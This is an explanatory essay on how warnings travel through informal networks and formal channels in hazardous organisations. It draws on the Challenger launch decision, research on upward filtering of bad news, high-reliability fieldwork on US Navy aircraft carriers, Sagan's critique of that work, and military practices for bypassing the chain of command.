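# Informal coordinators and unofficial networks in safety-critical organisations

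## What are informal coordinators, and how do formal channels lose information?

On 28 January 1986 the US space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had warned that cold weather could make the boosters' rubber seals fail. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who decided to launch did not know that the company had at first advised against it in writing, or that its engineers still objected.

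Organisations that run dangerous technology build official routes for warnings to reach somebody who can act. These routes sometimes fail, but information sometimes gets through anyway because one person knows another and calls them. Researchers have studied this mostly on aircraft carriers and in armed forces, hospitals and disaster response. Part of this work is called high-reliability research, the study of organisations that run hazardous, complex operations with far fewer serious failures than one would expect. How much of it applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence is a newer question, and there is less evidence on it.

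A *formal channel* is a route for information that the organisation has set up, such as a reporting line, an incident system or a review committee. An *informal network* is the pattern of who talks to, trusts or asks advice of whom, whether or not the organisation chart shows it. An *informal coordinator* is a person who links people or units and moves information between them without being assigned to do so. Many informal coordinators hold a *middle rank*, between those who decide policy and those who do the front-line work. Examples include middle managers, staff officers, senior enlisted personnel and technical leads. People at this rank are well placed to coordinate because they are close enough to the work to understand a technical warning and senior enough to know who could act on it.

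A *broker* is a person who links two groups that would otherwise have no connection. The term describes only the person's position in the network, so a broker may pass on all the information they receive or withhold it.

People don't always talk to, trust and seek advice from the same colleagues. Krackhardt and Hanson's *Informal Networks* (1993) maps these ties separately, using questionnaires that ask employees whom they talk to, whom they go to for help and whom they would trust with a concern. At one computer company (the names are fictional), many people relied on Tom Harris for technical advice, but he had a trust link with only one colleague. A task force he led was deadlocked within two months. It began to make progress again after the chief executive appointed a second leader, Bill Benson, whom people trusted. This matters for warnings because the person who best understands a fault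 may not be the person to whom others will admit one.

### Neighbouring roles

An informal coordinator affects what other people in an organisation know. People often confuse this role with that of an informal leader, who affects what others do and whom they follow despite the lack of a title. *The Hidden Side of Organizational Leadership*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article based on thirty major decisions at twelve companies, describes how informal leaders' influence runs through social networks and sometimes overrides the hierarchy. A coordinator, such as a clerk who always knows which surgeon to ring about which problem, may have no followers.

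Many informal coordinators are middle managers, but rank isn't part of the definition. A technician with no staff can be a coordinator if he is the only reason two departments hear of each other's faults. A middle manager doesn't become one just by stepping outside the job description. A production manager who quietly rewrites a schedule, for example, has exceeded her role but may have linked nobody.

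The official liaison does the same linking work as a duty, but the work is more visible to the organisation. A liaison officer who resigns leaves a vacancy on the chart that somebody fills, whereas the chart doesn't change when an informal coordinator resigns, so senior managers may find the loss hard to notice. Krackhardt and Hanson report that managers can usually diagram the ties of the five or six people closest to them and are mostly wrong about everyone else. The chief executive of a computer company they describe placed one of his division heads at the centre of the trust network, when the survey put the man at its margin. Consultants chose these cases to sell a method, so the error rate is unknown, though the mistake itself is plausible.

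### Upward filtering

People tend to tone down, delay or leave out bad news as they pass it up a hierarchy. This is called upward filtering, and some of it happens for reasons unrelated to hierarchy.

*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser. While a participant worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that an absent participant should call home for some good news or, in the other condition, some bad news. Both experimenters then left the room, and an actor playing the absent participant walked in. Of the 36 real participants, 35 told the actor that there was a message. When the news was good, 82 percent also said so, compared with only 26 percent when it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

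Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". In a follow-up two years later, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague varied who came back into the room. When it was the person the news concerned, every participant relayed good news but only half relayed bad news. When it was a neutral third party, 85 percent explained that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. This may explain why informal coordinators hear things that managers don't. An engineer may find it easier to tell a colleague in another department about a fault than to tell the manager whose project it threatens. This is an inference from experiments that used strangers in waiting rooms, where nobody's career was at stake.

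Besides staying silent, people in studies reviewed by Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, delayed bad news or made it sound more positive. Workers at an agency for disabled people, for example, took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an award. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports limits to the effect, from an experiment with "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders forwarded more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, and in Madrid they showed no such preference.

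People may hold back bad news because they fear blame or making a bad impression, or because they dislike causing distress. Experiments with strangers have mostly favoured the first explanation. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found the opposite among students who imagined that a close friend was asking about an exam result. Their reluctance averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did (standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12), and it made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. If this held at work, a promise of no retaliation would remove only part of the problem. But an engineer who reports a fault in her own division's product has much more reason to expect blame than a student who happens to see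 a friend's failed exam.

Hierarchy seems to make all this worse. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited through part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern they thought important with their bosses, though about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. The most common reason was fear that others would see or label them negatively, and so damage relationships they valued. A third of the sample had kept quiet about faulty processes or poor performance in the organisation itself, the category closest to a safety warning. The sample was small and came from fields such as consulting, finance and advertising, and a single occasion was enough to be counted among the 34. Earlier work that Milliken and colleagues review suggests that people filter information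 most when they want promotion and distrust their supervisor, though the findings conflict.

According to *Sounds of Silence*, managers regard negative feedback from subordinates as less accurate, less legitimate and more threatening to their own credibility than the same feedback from above. So a warning can be weakened twice, first when the sender softens it and then when the manager discounts what is left. *Can we talk?* (2021), a survey of employees in a large healthcare organisation, suggests that a good working relationship between the two helps.

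Head and colleagues' own experiment provides some evidence on the other side. Students playing middle managers had to pass budget decisions down to their subordinates. They delivered refusals face to face more often than by telephone or memo, although the researchers had predicted that they would choose more distant media. Unlike participants in the earlier studies, these students had explicit instructions to pass the news on. Passing news down is easier than passing it up, and the participants were again students. Still, the result counts in favour of giving somebody the job of carrying bad news rather than leaving it to goodwill.

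People can also distort a message as they pass it on, without meaning to suppress any of it. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) recount an older experiment in which people read arguments for and against a lower voting age, expecting to give a speech to a group that took one side. A week later they remembered the arguments that suited their audience better than the others. Manis and colleagues cautioned that the result may have had more than one cause. If the result holds, a manager preparing a briefing for an impatient superior may leave out the unwelcome points in good faith.

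### Knowledge divided between units

Filtering happens when someone has bad news and hesitates to pass it on. Warnings also get lost when nobody has enough information to recognise the problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the Challenger launch decision, called this "structural secrecy". According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, the division of labour, the segmentation of information, and barriers between work groups and up the hierarchy can keep people from seeing the whole picture even when nobody conceals anything. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a patient-safety website, puts more emphasis on people's habits and adds a tendency towards secrecy within each silo.

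*Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall center, recounts that Thiokol's engineers had discussed trouble with the booster joints and their seals, the O-rings, for years before the Challenger launch. They advised against launching below 53°F. Managers at Thiokol overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Marshall's project managers took part in that exchange, but the officials who made the final decision did not know about the recent history of the O-rings, the original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. They also had no clear understanding of concerns at Rockwell, another contractor, about ice on the launch pad. During the hearings, the commission's chairman, William Rogers, called the launch decision procedure "clearly flawed", Los Angeles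 Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported.

The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched had they known all the facts. It also found ordinary filtering over the preceding years. As the joint problems grew in number and severity, the commission wrote, NASA minimised them in management briefings and reports. On this reading, the accident happened because the officials were not informed, and one phone call bypassing the hierarchy might have prevented it.

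In her chapter of *NASA Cultures* (2006), Vaughan argues that engineers and managers together had come to regard the O-ring damage as acceptable, flight by flight. Each time the shuttle came home with more erosion than the design allowed, they analysed it, calculated that the joint could tolerate even more, and used that judgement as the precedent for the next flight. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. If she is right, a well-connected go-between in 1984 would have given senior managers the same reassuring opinion they were already getting from the formal reviews. By contrast, the objection on the night before launch named a specific temperature and was in writing, so an informal channel could have passed it on intact. The commission's account can therefore be right about the last night and Vaughan's about the years before.

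Knowledge is also divided in organisations outside spaceflight. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a heavy manufacturer that spent more than $30 million on a new production process. The vice president for research ran the project as his own territory, and his project director would not let the manager of the company's largest plant visit the pilot operation. Several managers in the research division thought the project was moving recklessly fast, but they felt powerless to take their objections above their director or vice president because the chain of command was "too sacred". The president and the board learned little of this until late. The article suggests that better links across departments might have made a vast difference. That may be right, but the process also failed technically, which better links would not have fixed. The case is useful here mainly as a reminder that informal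 coordinators do not appear just because they are needed.

### Overload and signals that fit no category

Even when a channel delivers every message, the receiver can miss the one that matters because there are too many to take in. The standard example is shift change in a hospital emergency room. *Collective consciousness and its pathologies* cites fieldwork by two research groups in which outgoing staff briefed incoming staff at speed, and overload became routine and a potential source of error. The evidence for overload is thinner than for filtering, but overload still deserves attention because an organisation that worries about silence will ask for more reports, which makes overload worse. A coordinator can help with both problems by knowing which three of two hundred reports a particular director needs to read tonight, but will add to the overload by forwarding everything.

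Formal channels fail to capture some signals properly because they have no suitable category for them. Incident systems and risk reviews sort reports into categories that determine who will look at them. Vaughan describes three kinds of signal that misled NASA before both the Challenger accident and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Mixed signals occurred when a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the fault. Weak signals came from circumstances so unusual that a repeat looked unlikely. Routine signals were so frequent that people took them as proof that the machine was working as predicted. Over time, NASA lowered the official risk category of both O-ring erosion and the foam that broke off the external fuel tank.

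The shuttle's foam debris shows how classifying a problem can affect the response to it. From the design stage on, NASA expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for replacing them. When debris damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, NASA therefore classified the damage as a maintenance problem, which was not a reason to halt flights. Before Challenger, worried engineers had written memos about the O-rings, but Vaughan found neither worried engineers nor such memos about the foam. In such cases, an informal conversation has an advantage over a form because one person can tell another that something looks odd without first classifying it, but this only helps if somebody finds it odd.

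### Westrum's three types of organisation

How much of a warning gets lost depends a good deal on what happens to the people who bring it. Ron Westrum, a sociologist who studied aviation, medicine and other hazardous fields, sorted organisations by how they handle information, especially when it is unwelcome. The table follows the version for software teams in DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, except for the last row, which comes from *The case for change*, a paper on aviation workers.

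| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Power | Rules | Performance |
| Messengers | Punished | Neglected | Trained |
| Links between units ("bridging") | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
| Information | Hidden | Restrained | Valued |

Some versions, such as McGill University's *DevOps and the Importance of Culture*, say more bluntly that the pathological organisation shoots its messengers. The neglected messenger of the bureaucratic type is probably more common. Nobody punishes her, but her report goes to the right office and nothing follows. NASA, as Vaughan describes it, was close to the bureaucratic type. It was loyal to hierarchy and believed that anyone who had followed all the rules had done everything possible for safety.

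Informal coordinators do what Westrum's typology calls bridging. The typology implies that they have the most room to do it in generative organisations, whose formal channels probably lose the least information. Where leaders punish messengers, people most need a side route, but offering one is also riskiest. Westrum also lists three features of good information: it answers the receiver's questions, arrives in time, and comes in a form the receiver can use. A report can go up through every level on schedule and still leave the receiver's questions unanswered or be hard to use. A coordinator who knows both sides can often fix these problems by rephrasing the report.

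The typology rests largely on case studies, which weakens it as evidence because an observer who already knows that an organisation had a disaster can easily call its culture pathological. Westrum himself treats the link between culture and safety as a hypothesis with some support.

### A worked example of loss in a relay

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any measurement. Suppose that a warning has to pass through four levels of management before it reaches someone who can stop an operation, and that each level passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it arrives is

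0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

Every manager in this chain forwards four warnings out of five, which sounds respectable, and most warnings still never arrive.

If an engineer also knows a deputy at the top, and a warning sent by that side route gets through half the time regardless of what happens in the formal channel, the warning is lost only when both routes fail. The probability of that is 0.59 × 0.5 ≈ 0.30, so the warning arrives with a probability of about 0.70. To match this without the side route, each of the four levels would have to forward about 92 percent of warnings instead of 80. One mediocre personal contact therefore appears to help as much as a considerable reform of the hierarchy.

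The weak assumption is that the informal route is independent of the formal channel. Both may depend on the same engineer speaking up first. If the engineer does so with probability 0.8, the chance that the warning arrives falls from 0.70 to 0.8 × 0.70 ≈ 0.56. The people on both routes may also share an employer, a deadline and a fear of the same vice president. Or they may share a belief, as NASA's engineers and managers did about the O-rings, and then both routes fail on the same warnings.

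If the two routes are not independent, their success rates of 0.41 and 0.5 are compatible with any overall chance of delivery between 0.50 and 0.91. The chance is 0.50 if the side route also delivers every warning that the hierarchy delivers, and 0.91 if the two never deliver the same warning. The latter would be roughly the case if people turned to their contacts only after the official route had failed them. The four levels of the hierarchy need not be independent of one another either. If whatever persuades one manager to forward a warning persuades all of them, the formal channel alone delivers 80 percent of warnings. Judging an informal coordinator's value therefore requires knowing which warnings the formal channel loses and whether the coordinator hears about them.

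## What did researchers see on aircraft carriers and in similar organisations?

High-reliability research began in the mid-1980s with a group at the University of California, Berkeley, whose core members were the political scientists Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin and the organisational psychologist Karlene Roberts. They studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. The carriers are the most useful case here because a warship has about as steep a hierarchy as any organisation, yet the researchers found that much of the information that kept its crew alive travelled outside the chain of command.

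### Fieldwork at sea

In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that the project began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, which people from the other two organisations also attended. The researchers decided early on that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use, since both rely on the person asking already knowing roughly what is going on, so they went to sea and watched instead. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how they followed the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains in all, from training off California across the Pacific to the South China Sea. Roberts also observed the first sea trials of a third carrier, the Theodore Roosevelt.

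The researchers were puzzled that the Navy seemed to ignore the usual advice for doing dangerous work well. Air traffic controllers and grid operators relied on long training, careful selection and stable teams, but a carrier's crew was young and mostly inexperienced. Half of its officers left every year, and almost the whole crew changed about every forty months.

Newcomers could not learn how the ship worked just by reading, either. The manuals covered single tasks in detail, and the written flight rules were largely a record of past mistakes, so people could learn from them what to avoid but little about how to do the job well. Even carriers of the same class differed in equipment and habits. One of the researchers tried arranging aircraft on the model that the crew used for planning, and jammed the deck so badly that a real aircraft would have had to go over the side. The crew of the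 Carl Vinson also tried to introduce a computer system called ZOG, which required somebody to enter nearly everything about running the ship. Entering it all proved close to impossible, probably because no single person in the Navy knew all of it.

### Chief petty officers and what they carried

Rochlin and colleagues name three mechanisms that preserved the knowledge missing from the manuals, even though the crew was not stable. The first is the chief petty officers, who hold the top enlisted grades, just below the officers. Very few stayed on the same ship for many years, but many had served for a long time in one specialty and moved among similar ships, so a chief who joined a carrier brought what he had learned on his last ship.

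The second mechanism was the experience that many officers, and some of the crew, brought from other jobs on other carriers. The third was turnover. The Navy replaced people continually, even during deployments, so a ship didn't lose all its experienced hands at once unless it went in for a major refit. Everyone except the most junior was always teaching as well as learning. Lessons also spread as "sea stories". The air boatswains, the specialists who run the launching and landing gear, had recently founded an association that met once a year to exchange information.

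Young officers outranked the chiefs but had to learn the details of the work from them, and had to earn their respect to do so. New officers brought new ideas, old chiefs argued for tradition, and at best both sides ended up re-examining even the standard procedures. Rochlin and colleagues therefore credit the turnover with keeping the crew from growing complacent. But they acknowledge that turnover also meant an officer with a talent for some task might never perform it at sea again, and that improvements often disappeared before anyone else adopted them.

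The best evidence that this knowledge mattered comes from crews that lacked it. The first crew of a new carrier could not arrange aircraft on the deck effectively, partly because the shipyard had installed the planning model at right angles to the deck it represented. On another ship, the Navy cut two weeks from the training period before deployment to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean, and the observers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. These are observers' impressions of two ships, and the second crew had also practised less, but they are the closest the study comes to comparing crews with and without the shared experience.

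The chiefs only partly fit the definition of an informal coordinator, because running their specialty and much of their teaching were assigned work. But as the Navy kept moving them between ships, they also carried techniques from one to another, which nobody had assigned them to do. Because many chiefs shared this knowledge, a carrier could presumably lose one without losing the function he served, a protection that a company with one experienced engineer who knows everybody doesn't have.

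Rochlin (1989), in *The Case for Experiential Knowledge*, a draft paper for a safety workshop, places such people in a longer history. Early factories depended on foremen and other go-betweens to translate between managers and workers. As plants became more complex, they also depended on experienced workers, such as the man who could tell from the sound of a boiler that it was about to break down. These people rarely had much status or pay. Rochlin argues that this did little harm as long as there was time to pass their knowledge up and down the hierarchy before somebody had to act. In aircraft, power grids and nuclear plants there is often too little time for this, so it matters much more whether the person who notices the problem has any authority.

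### How units negotiated the next day's flying

Planning a day of flight operations meant reconciling conflicting demands. The mission required certain flights, pilots needed training and flight hours, mechanics needed aircraft on the ground, and other crews had to load weapons and find room to move the planes. Formally, a commander could have settled these conflicts by giving orders.

In practice, officers from the various units negotiated with each other almost continuously, in person and by telephone. Each officer resisted demands that would endanger his unit's safety or future performance, and pressed the other units for as much support as he could get. Most disputes ended in agreement. In the rare cases when the officers reached an impasse, they appealed to a superior, who settled the matter with an order.

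This way of planning may also have reduced upward filtering. An officer who wants to refuse a request for six aircraft has a good reason to mention that two have faulty hydraulics, because the fault justifies his refusal. Under a purely top-down plan, he would be embarrassed to explain the same fault afterwards. This is an inference from how the bargaining worked, since the researchers did not track individual pieces of information.

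Rochlin and colleagues called rank and hierarchy on the carrier "the lubricant that makes the informal processes work". Everyone knew everyone else's standing, and fixed rules governed promotion, so officers didn't have to fight for position each time they negotiated. Officers of the same rank competed for good ratings, but each of them gained if the ship as a whole did well and suffered if his unit did badly. The researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague, behaviour they considered common in civilian organisations. They relied partly on what officers told them about this, and they expected more politics at ranks above captain.

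Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to halt flying, without asking anyone first, if he saw certain dangers. Superiors might criticise his judgement later, but they did not punish him for being wrong, and they often praised him in public if he was right. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of a later paper, mentions a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though his report grounded all the aircraft.

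A sailor could stop a landing in seconds because of something he saw on deck, but it was harder to tell the fleet's leadership that the whole crew needed another fortnight of training. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that hated to admit that a ship was not ready until the situation was already serious. It seems to have filtered this kind of bad news much as other organisations do.

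### Many listeners on the same circuit

Besides discussing plans, people on a carrier constantly overheard each other's work. The clearest example is the arresting gear, the cables that stop an aircraft as it lands. Each cable runs to an engine below deck that absorbs the force, and a separate team sets each of the four engines by hand for the speed and weight of the incoming aircraft. If the weight setting is too high, the engine can tear out the aircraft's tail hook, and if it is too low, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

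Up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening to the voice circuit, or net, on which the crew passed these settings, and people in two other places repeated them aloud. The chatter at first sounded incoherent to the researchers. They came to think that experienced sailors listened for departures from the routine instead of following every word, and reacted to those departures almost instantly. Similarly, several people in the combat centre were "just watching" somebody else's job.

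Like informal coordination, such listening gives people knowledge of work that isn't theirs. But the Navy had deliberately set up the circuits and the repetition of settings. The crew added the habit of listening well, which depended on knowing enough about other people's jobs to hear when something was wrong.

Having many listeners doesn't guarantee that someone will catch an error. In July 1988 another US Navy ship, the cruiser USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. Rochlin (1990) treated the case as a failure of control in a complex military system in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*. Extra listeners help when they can check a report against something else they know, but may add nothing if they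 have only the report.

### Networks that form before a crisis, and three patterns of authority

Rochlin's 1989 article *Informal Organizational Networking as a Crisis-Avoidance Strategy* is devoted to the informal side of the carriers. As its title suggests, he saw contacts between people in different units as a way to deal with trouble before it became a crisis. In a workshop paper the same year, he summed up the carrier research by saying that people relied mostly on experience, which the Navy took care to cultivate, to interpret what was happening across the whole system and fit it together. He reported similar observations from air traffic control, power grids, and oil- and gas-fired power stations.

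The organisational scholars Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later described much the same thing in a 1999 paper. According to Psych Safety's summary, people with relevant knowledge form a temporary network around a problem and disband once it has passed. Such networks are hard to study because their successes leave little evidence. If three people sort out a fuel problem by telephone and the aircraft land safely, there may be no accident report, and perhaps no record that they spoke.

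In a 1991 paper, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, La Porte and Paula Consolini explain when this informal mode takes over by distinguishing three patterns of authority in the same organisation. In routine work, people follow rank and written procedure. At high tempo, such as when many aircraft are taking off and landing, whoever has the skill for the task makes the decisions, so an officer may take direction from a chief. In an emergency, such as a fire on deck, people take up duties they have rehearsed for that event.

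The high-tempo pattern starts when the load increases, with more aircraft to handle and less time between them. The emergency pattern starts when someone recognises a sign of a specific danger. A senior officer told Rochlin and colleagues something similar, that different structures were laid over the formal one at different times, depending on the task. Many officers changed roles numerous times in a busy day.

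Carrier crews handled emergencies by a drill and relied most on informal authority when work was intense but still under control. This is closer to the reverse of the common assumption that an organisation falls back on its informal network when disaster strikes. A problem that builds up slowly, like the damage to the seals in the years before Challenger, causes neither a rush of work nor an alarm, so an organisation that behaves like a carrier would handle it in the routine pattern. In that pattern, rank matters most and people have the most reason to soften bad news.

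### Attention to others' work and deference to expertise

In 1993, Weick and Roberts tried to explain how people on a flight deck think when things go well. Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations* quotes their definition of a collective mind as "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system". This means that each person keeps in mind that their work connects with what others are doing, and adjusts it to suit the whole. For example, the sailor who sets an arresting engine has some picture of the pilot's approach and of what will happen on deck if the landing fails. People who lose that picture can cause an accident even if they perform their own tasks correctly.

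This suggests another way to get information between units. An organisation can depend on a few go-betweens who understand several kinds of work, or it can teach most people enough about their neighbours' work that they need a go-between less often. The carriers did both. Teaching most people takes a lot of training time, which may be why organisations that don't train constantly rely on go-betweens.

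Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld used the accumulated research to develop a general account of how people in reliable organisations think. According to Psych Safety, their paper lists five habits: worrying about small failures, distrusting simple explanations, paying attention to operations as they happen, preparing to recover from surprises, and letting the people who know most make decisions. The paper called the last habit "underspecification of structures". Weick and Sutcliffe later gave it a better name, "deference to expertise".

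Roberts describes decisions moving to experts, whatever their rank, in emergencies and at high tempo, while routine decisions stay with the hierarchy. Psych Safety's summary leaves out this limit and says that decisions go to whoever has the relevant knowledge, whatever their position. A company that adopts the broader version goes beyond what the Berkeley group reported from the carriers. Roberts finds it disconcerting that "HRO", the abbreviation for high-reliability organisation, has become a marketing label.

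Deference also works only if people can tell who the expert is. On a carrier, a chief's rating and years of service made this fairly obvious, and officers had watched him work. An engineer in a young company may know more than anybody else about a certain fault without any visible sign of it, so she can't make the decision unless somebody knows to call her. Informal coordinators help because they often know who has which expertise.

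### How good is the evidence?

The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records. This makes it hard to say what produced the records, since badly run organisations may also have long-serving staff and a lot of arguing over the telephone. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers pick their cases by the outcome they want to explain. She also notes that the group studied only parts of larger organisations. Flight operations are only one part of a carrier's work, and nobody worked out how much their reliability contributed to that of the ship or the Navy.

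A comparison group would have helped, and Rochlin and colleagues pointed to one, a large new carrier that the Soviet Union was building. They described the Soviet navy as more rigid and formal than the American one, with much less training on the job, and predicted that it would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance. But the Soviet navy also had no experience with large carriers, so slow progress would not have shown that rigidity was the cause.

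The researchers could board the ships only because the Navy let them. In their 1987 article in the Naval War College Review, they thank the Navy as a "gracious host" and warn against budget cuts that would reduce time at sea. The relationship stayed friendly, and decades later the captain of the ship that Weick and Roberts had studied discussed their paper on a podcast, Talking About Organizations' *With Special Guest U.S. Navy Rear Admiral Tom Mercer*. Friendly access does not make the observations wrong, but a sailor with a serious complaint about his captain might well have kept it from the captain's guests. The 1987 article does include unflattering details, including that the Enterprise ran aground off San Diego, possibly in part because of an overambitious exercise.

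The accident figures are also less certain than they look. By April 1987 the Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, which required about a million engine settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. For the fleet as a whole, Rochlin and colleagues had to ask experienced chiefs and air boatswains, who thought there had been perhaps six or seven serious errors in twenty years. From this the researchers estimated a rate of about one serious error per million settings.

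If that estimate is right, a ship with average safety would make about one serious error in the Enterprise's million settings, and would have about a 37 percent chance of making none. The Carl Vinson's crew recalled no reportable incident in the ship's first 70,000 landings, but an average ship would have about a three in four chance of matching that. So neither record shows that the ship was unusually careful. The fleet's estimated rate is impressive, but it covers only one kind of error and depends on the memories of people who were proud of their work.

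It is also hard to tell from observation which habits matter. Roberts retells an army story, which she calls apocryphal, about a gun crew in which one man stood to the side with his arm out and fist clenched whenever the gun fired. A veteran explained that the man was holding the horses, which the army no longer used. She suspects that some of what the group saw on the carriers was of this kind. The negotiation and the chiefs' teaching have plausible uses, but that doesn't prove they prevented accidents.

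Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), however, argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) accepts that the research has identified ways of communicating that help safety, but criticises it for simplifying the processes that stop its recommendations from working.

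### Sagan's objection and the Berkeley reply

The best-known challenge came from the political scientist Scott Sagan. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used formerly classified archives to reconstruct a series of close calls with American nuclear weapons. The military seemed to be a model of high reliability because it had kept these weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan argued that this safety record hid how dangerous the system had been.

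Sagan built on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some technologies are so complex, and their parts so closely linked, that accidents are bound to happen. Sagan's conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why nuclear weapons can't be perfectly safe. Adding backup devices to a complex system often creates hidden ways for several of them to fail together. The parts also depend tightly on each other, so one failure quickly leads to the next. Finally, the people involved have narrow interests, which limit what the organisation learns from accidents and near-accidents.

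One incident in his book took place on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm instead gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Someone drove a car onto the runway and signalled the pilots to stop.

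The alarm that created the danger was itself a safety device. The car's role can be read in two ways. Supporters of the Berkeley view can say that the organisation had people who noticed a mistake and corrected it in time, much like the sailor who halts a landing. For Sagan, the episode shows that safety depended on individual good sense and luck, which no organisation can count on at the right moment. Many near-accidents fit both readings. On either reading, somebody improvised because the official system had sent the wrong message.

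La Porte replied in 1994 with *A Strawman Speaks Up*, an article in a journal symposium on the book. He protested that Sagan had turned the group's findings into a theory it had never held. The Berkeley researchers had described how certain organisations achieved very good records under difficult conditions. They had not claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents, or that others would become safe by copying the carriers.

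The reply is fair as far as the 1987 article goes, which calls its own conclusions preliminary and says that a wrong setting could still destroy an aircraft. But the reply also makes the Berkeley position much harder to test, because no single accident can refute the claim that some organisations do well most of the time. Nor does it answer Sagan's point about learning from near-accidents. On the carriers, for example, the Navy did not document wrong arresting-gear settings that somebody corrected before the aircraft landed, so nobody could count how often one of the dozen listeners had prevented a crash.

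## How do armed forces pass information outside the chain of command?

The crew of an aircraft carrier work within a few hundred metres of one another and can listen to the same circuits. An army may stretch across hundreds of miles, so its commander depends mostly on reports from other headquarters.

A chain of command gives every soldier one superior to obey, which prevents contradictory orders and makes clear who answers for a failure. Reports usually go back up the same line, from battalion to brigade, division, corps and army. At each step, a headquarters has to wait for its subordinates' reports, combine them and write its own. If each of the five headquarters took an hour (an invented figure), the army commander would read about the battle as it stood five hours earlier, without the details that somebody along the way had thought unimportant.

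*The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985), a historical study for the US Army's staff college, gives several reasons why routine reports fail even when nobody is hiding anything. A 1937 textbook from the same college attributed these failures to forgetfulness, stress and trouble with communications. In the Second World War, staff officers had instructions to keep higher headquarters informed, but many were too busy with other duties to give this their full attention. Reports also tend to leave out whatever is hard to count. Napoleon found that his commanders' reports lacked detail and often neglected morale and the quality of leadership, or gave a biased account of them. Commanders who led poorly were probably the least likely to report it.

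Faster equipment did not keep commanders well informed. British generals in the First World War had telegraphs, telephones and wireless, and tried to run battles from headquarters well behind the front. At the Somme in 1916, the army lost almost 60,000 men in a single day. Its commanders took days to understand how bad the defeat was, because their reports came from divisional headquarters that were also too far back to know what was happening.

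### The directed telescope

In *Command in War*, the military historian Martin van Creveld described command in battle as a search for certainty. He used the term "directed telescope" for one of the oldest ways to get it. A commander picks a few trusted officers, sends them to look at a particular part of his own army, and has them report directly to him. Because the commander assigns them this task, they are a second formal channel that bypasses the chain of command, not informal coordinators.

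Napoleon supplemented the normal reports by sending aides to gather information. He ordered one of them, Lebrun, to visit a corps and report on its commander, infantry, artillery, stores and hospitals, and on the rumours going around. The commander was unlikely to include most of this in his own reports.

Such officers can also explain a commander's thinking to others. Before the battle of Petersburg in the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses Grant asked his aides to discuss his plans with him until they knew what he would want in any situation. He then sent them to the critical points of the line. If there was no time to contact headquarters, they were to explain his views to the commanders there and urge them to act without waiting for his orders. Griffin places observers on a scale that runs from couriers to officers who direct changes in the commander's name. He found them least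 useful as couriers, but their power to give orders to more senior officers caused most of the resentment.

Van Creveld argued that a commander who lacks information can process more of it or organise the work so that he needs less. Grant's opponent, Robert E. Lee, at first took the second approach. He gave simple orders and trusted his generals to carry them out as he intended, so he saw no need to check on them. After the Seven Days' Battles of 1862, he realised that he could not tell what his division commanders were doing during a fight. In March 1863 he asked the Confederate president for a corps of trained staff officers, who were not to be the commanders' relatives or friends, to see that the army obeyed its orders.

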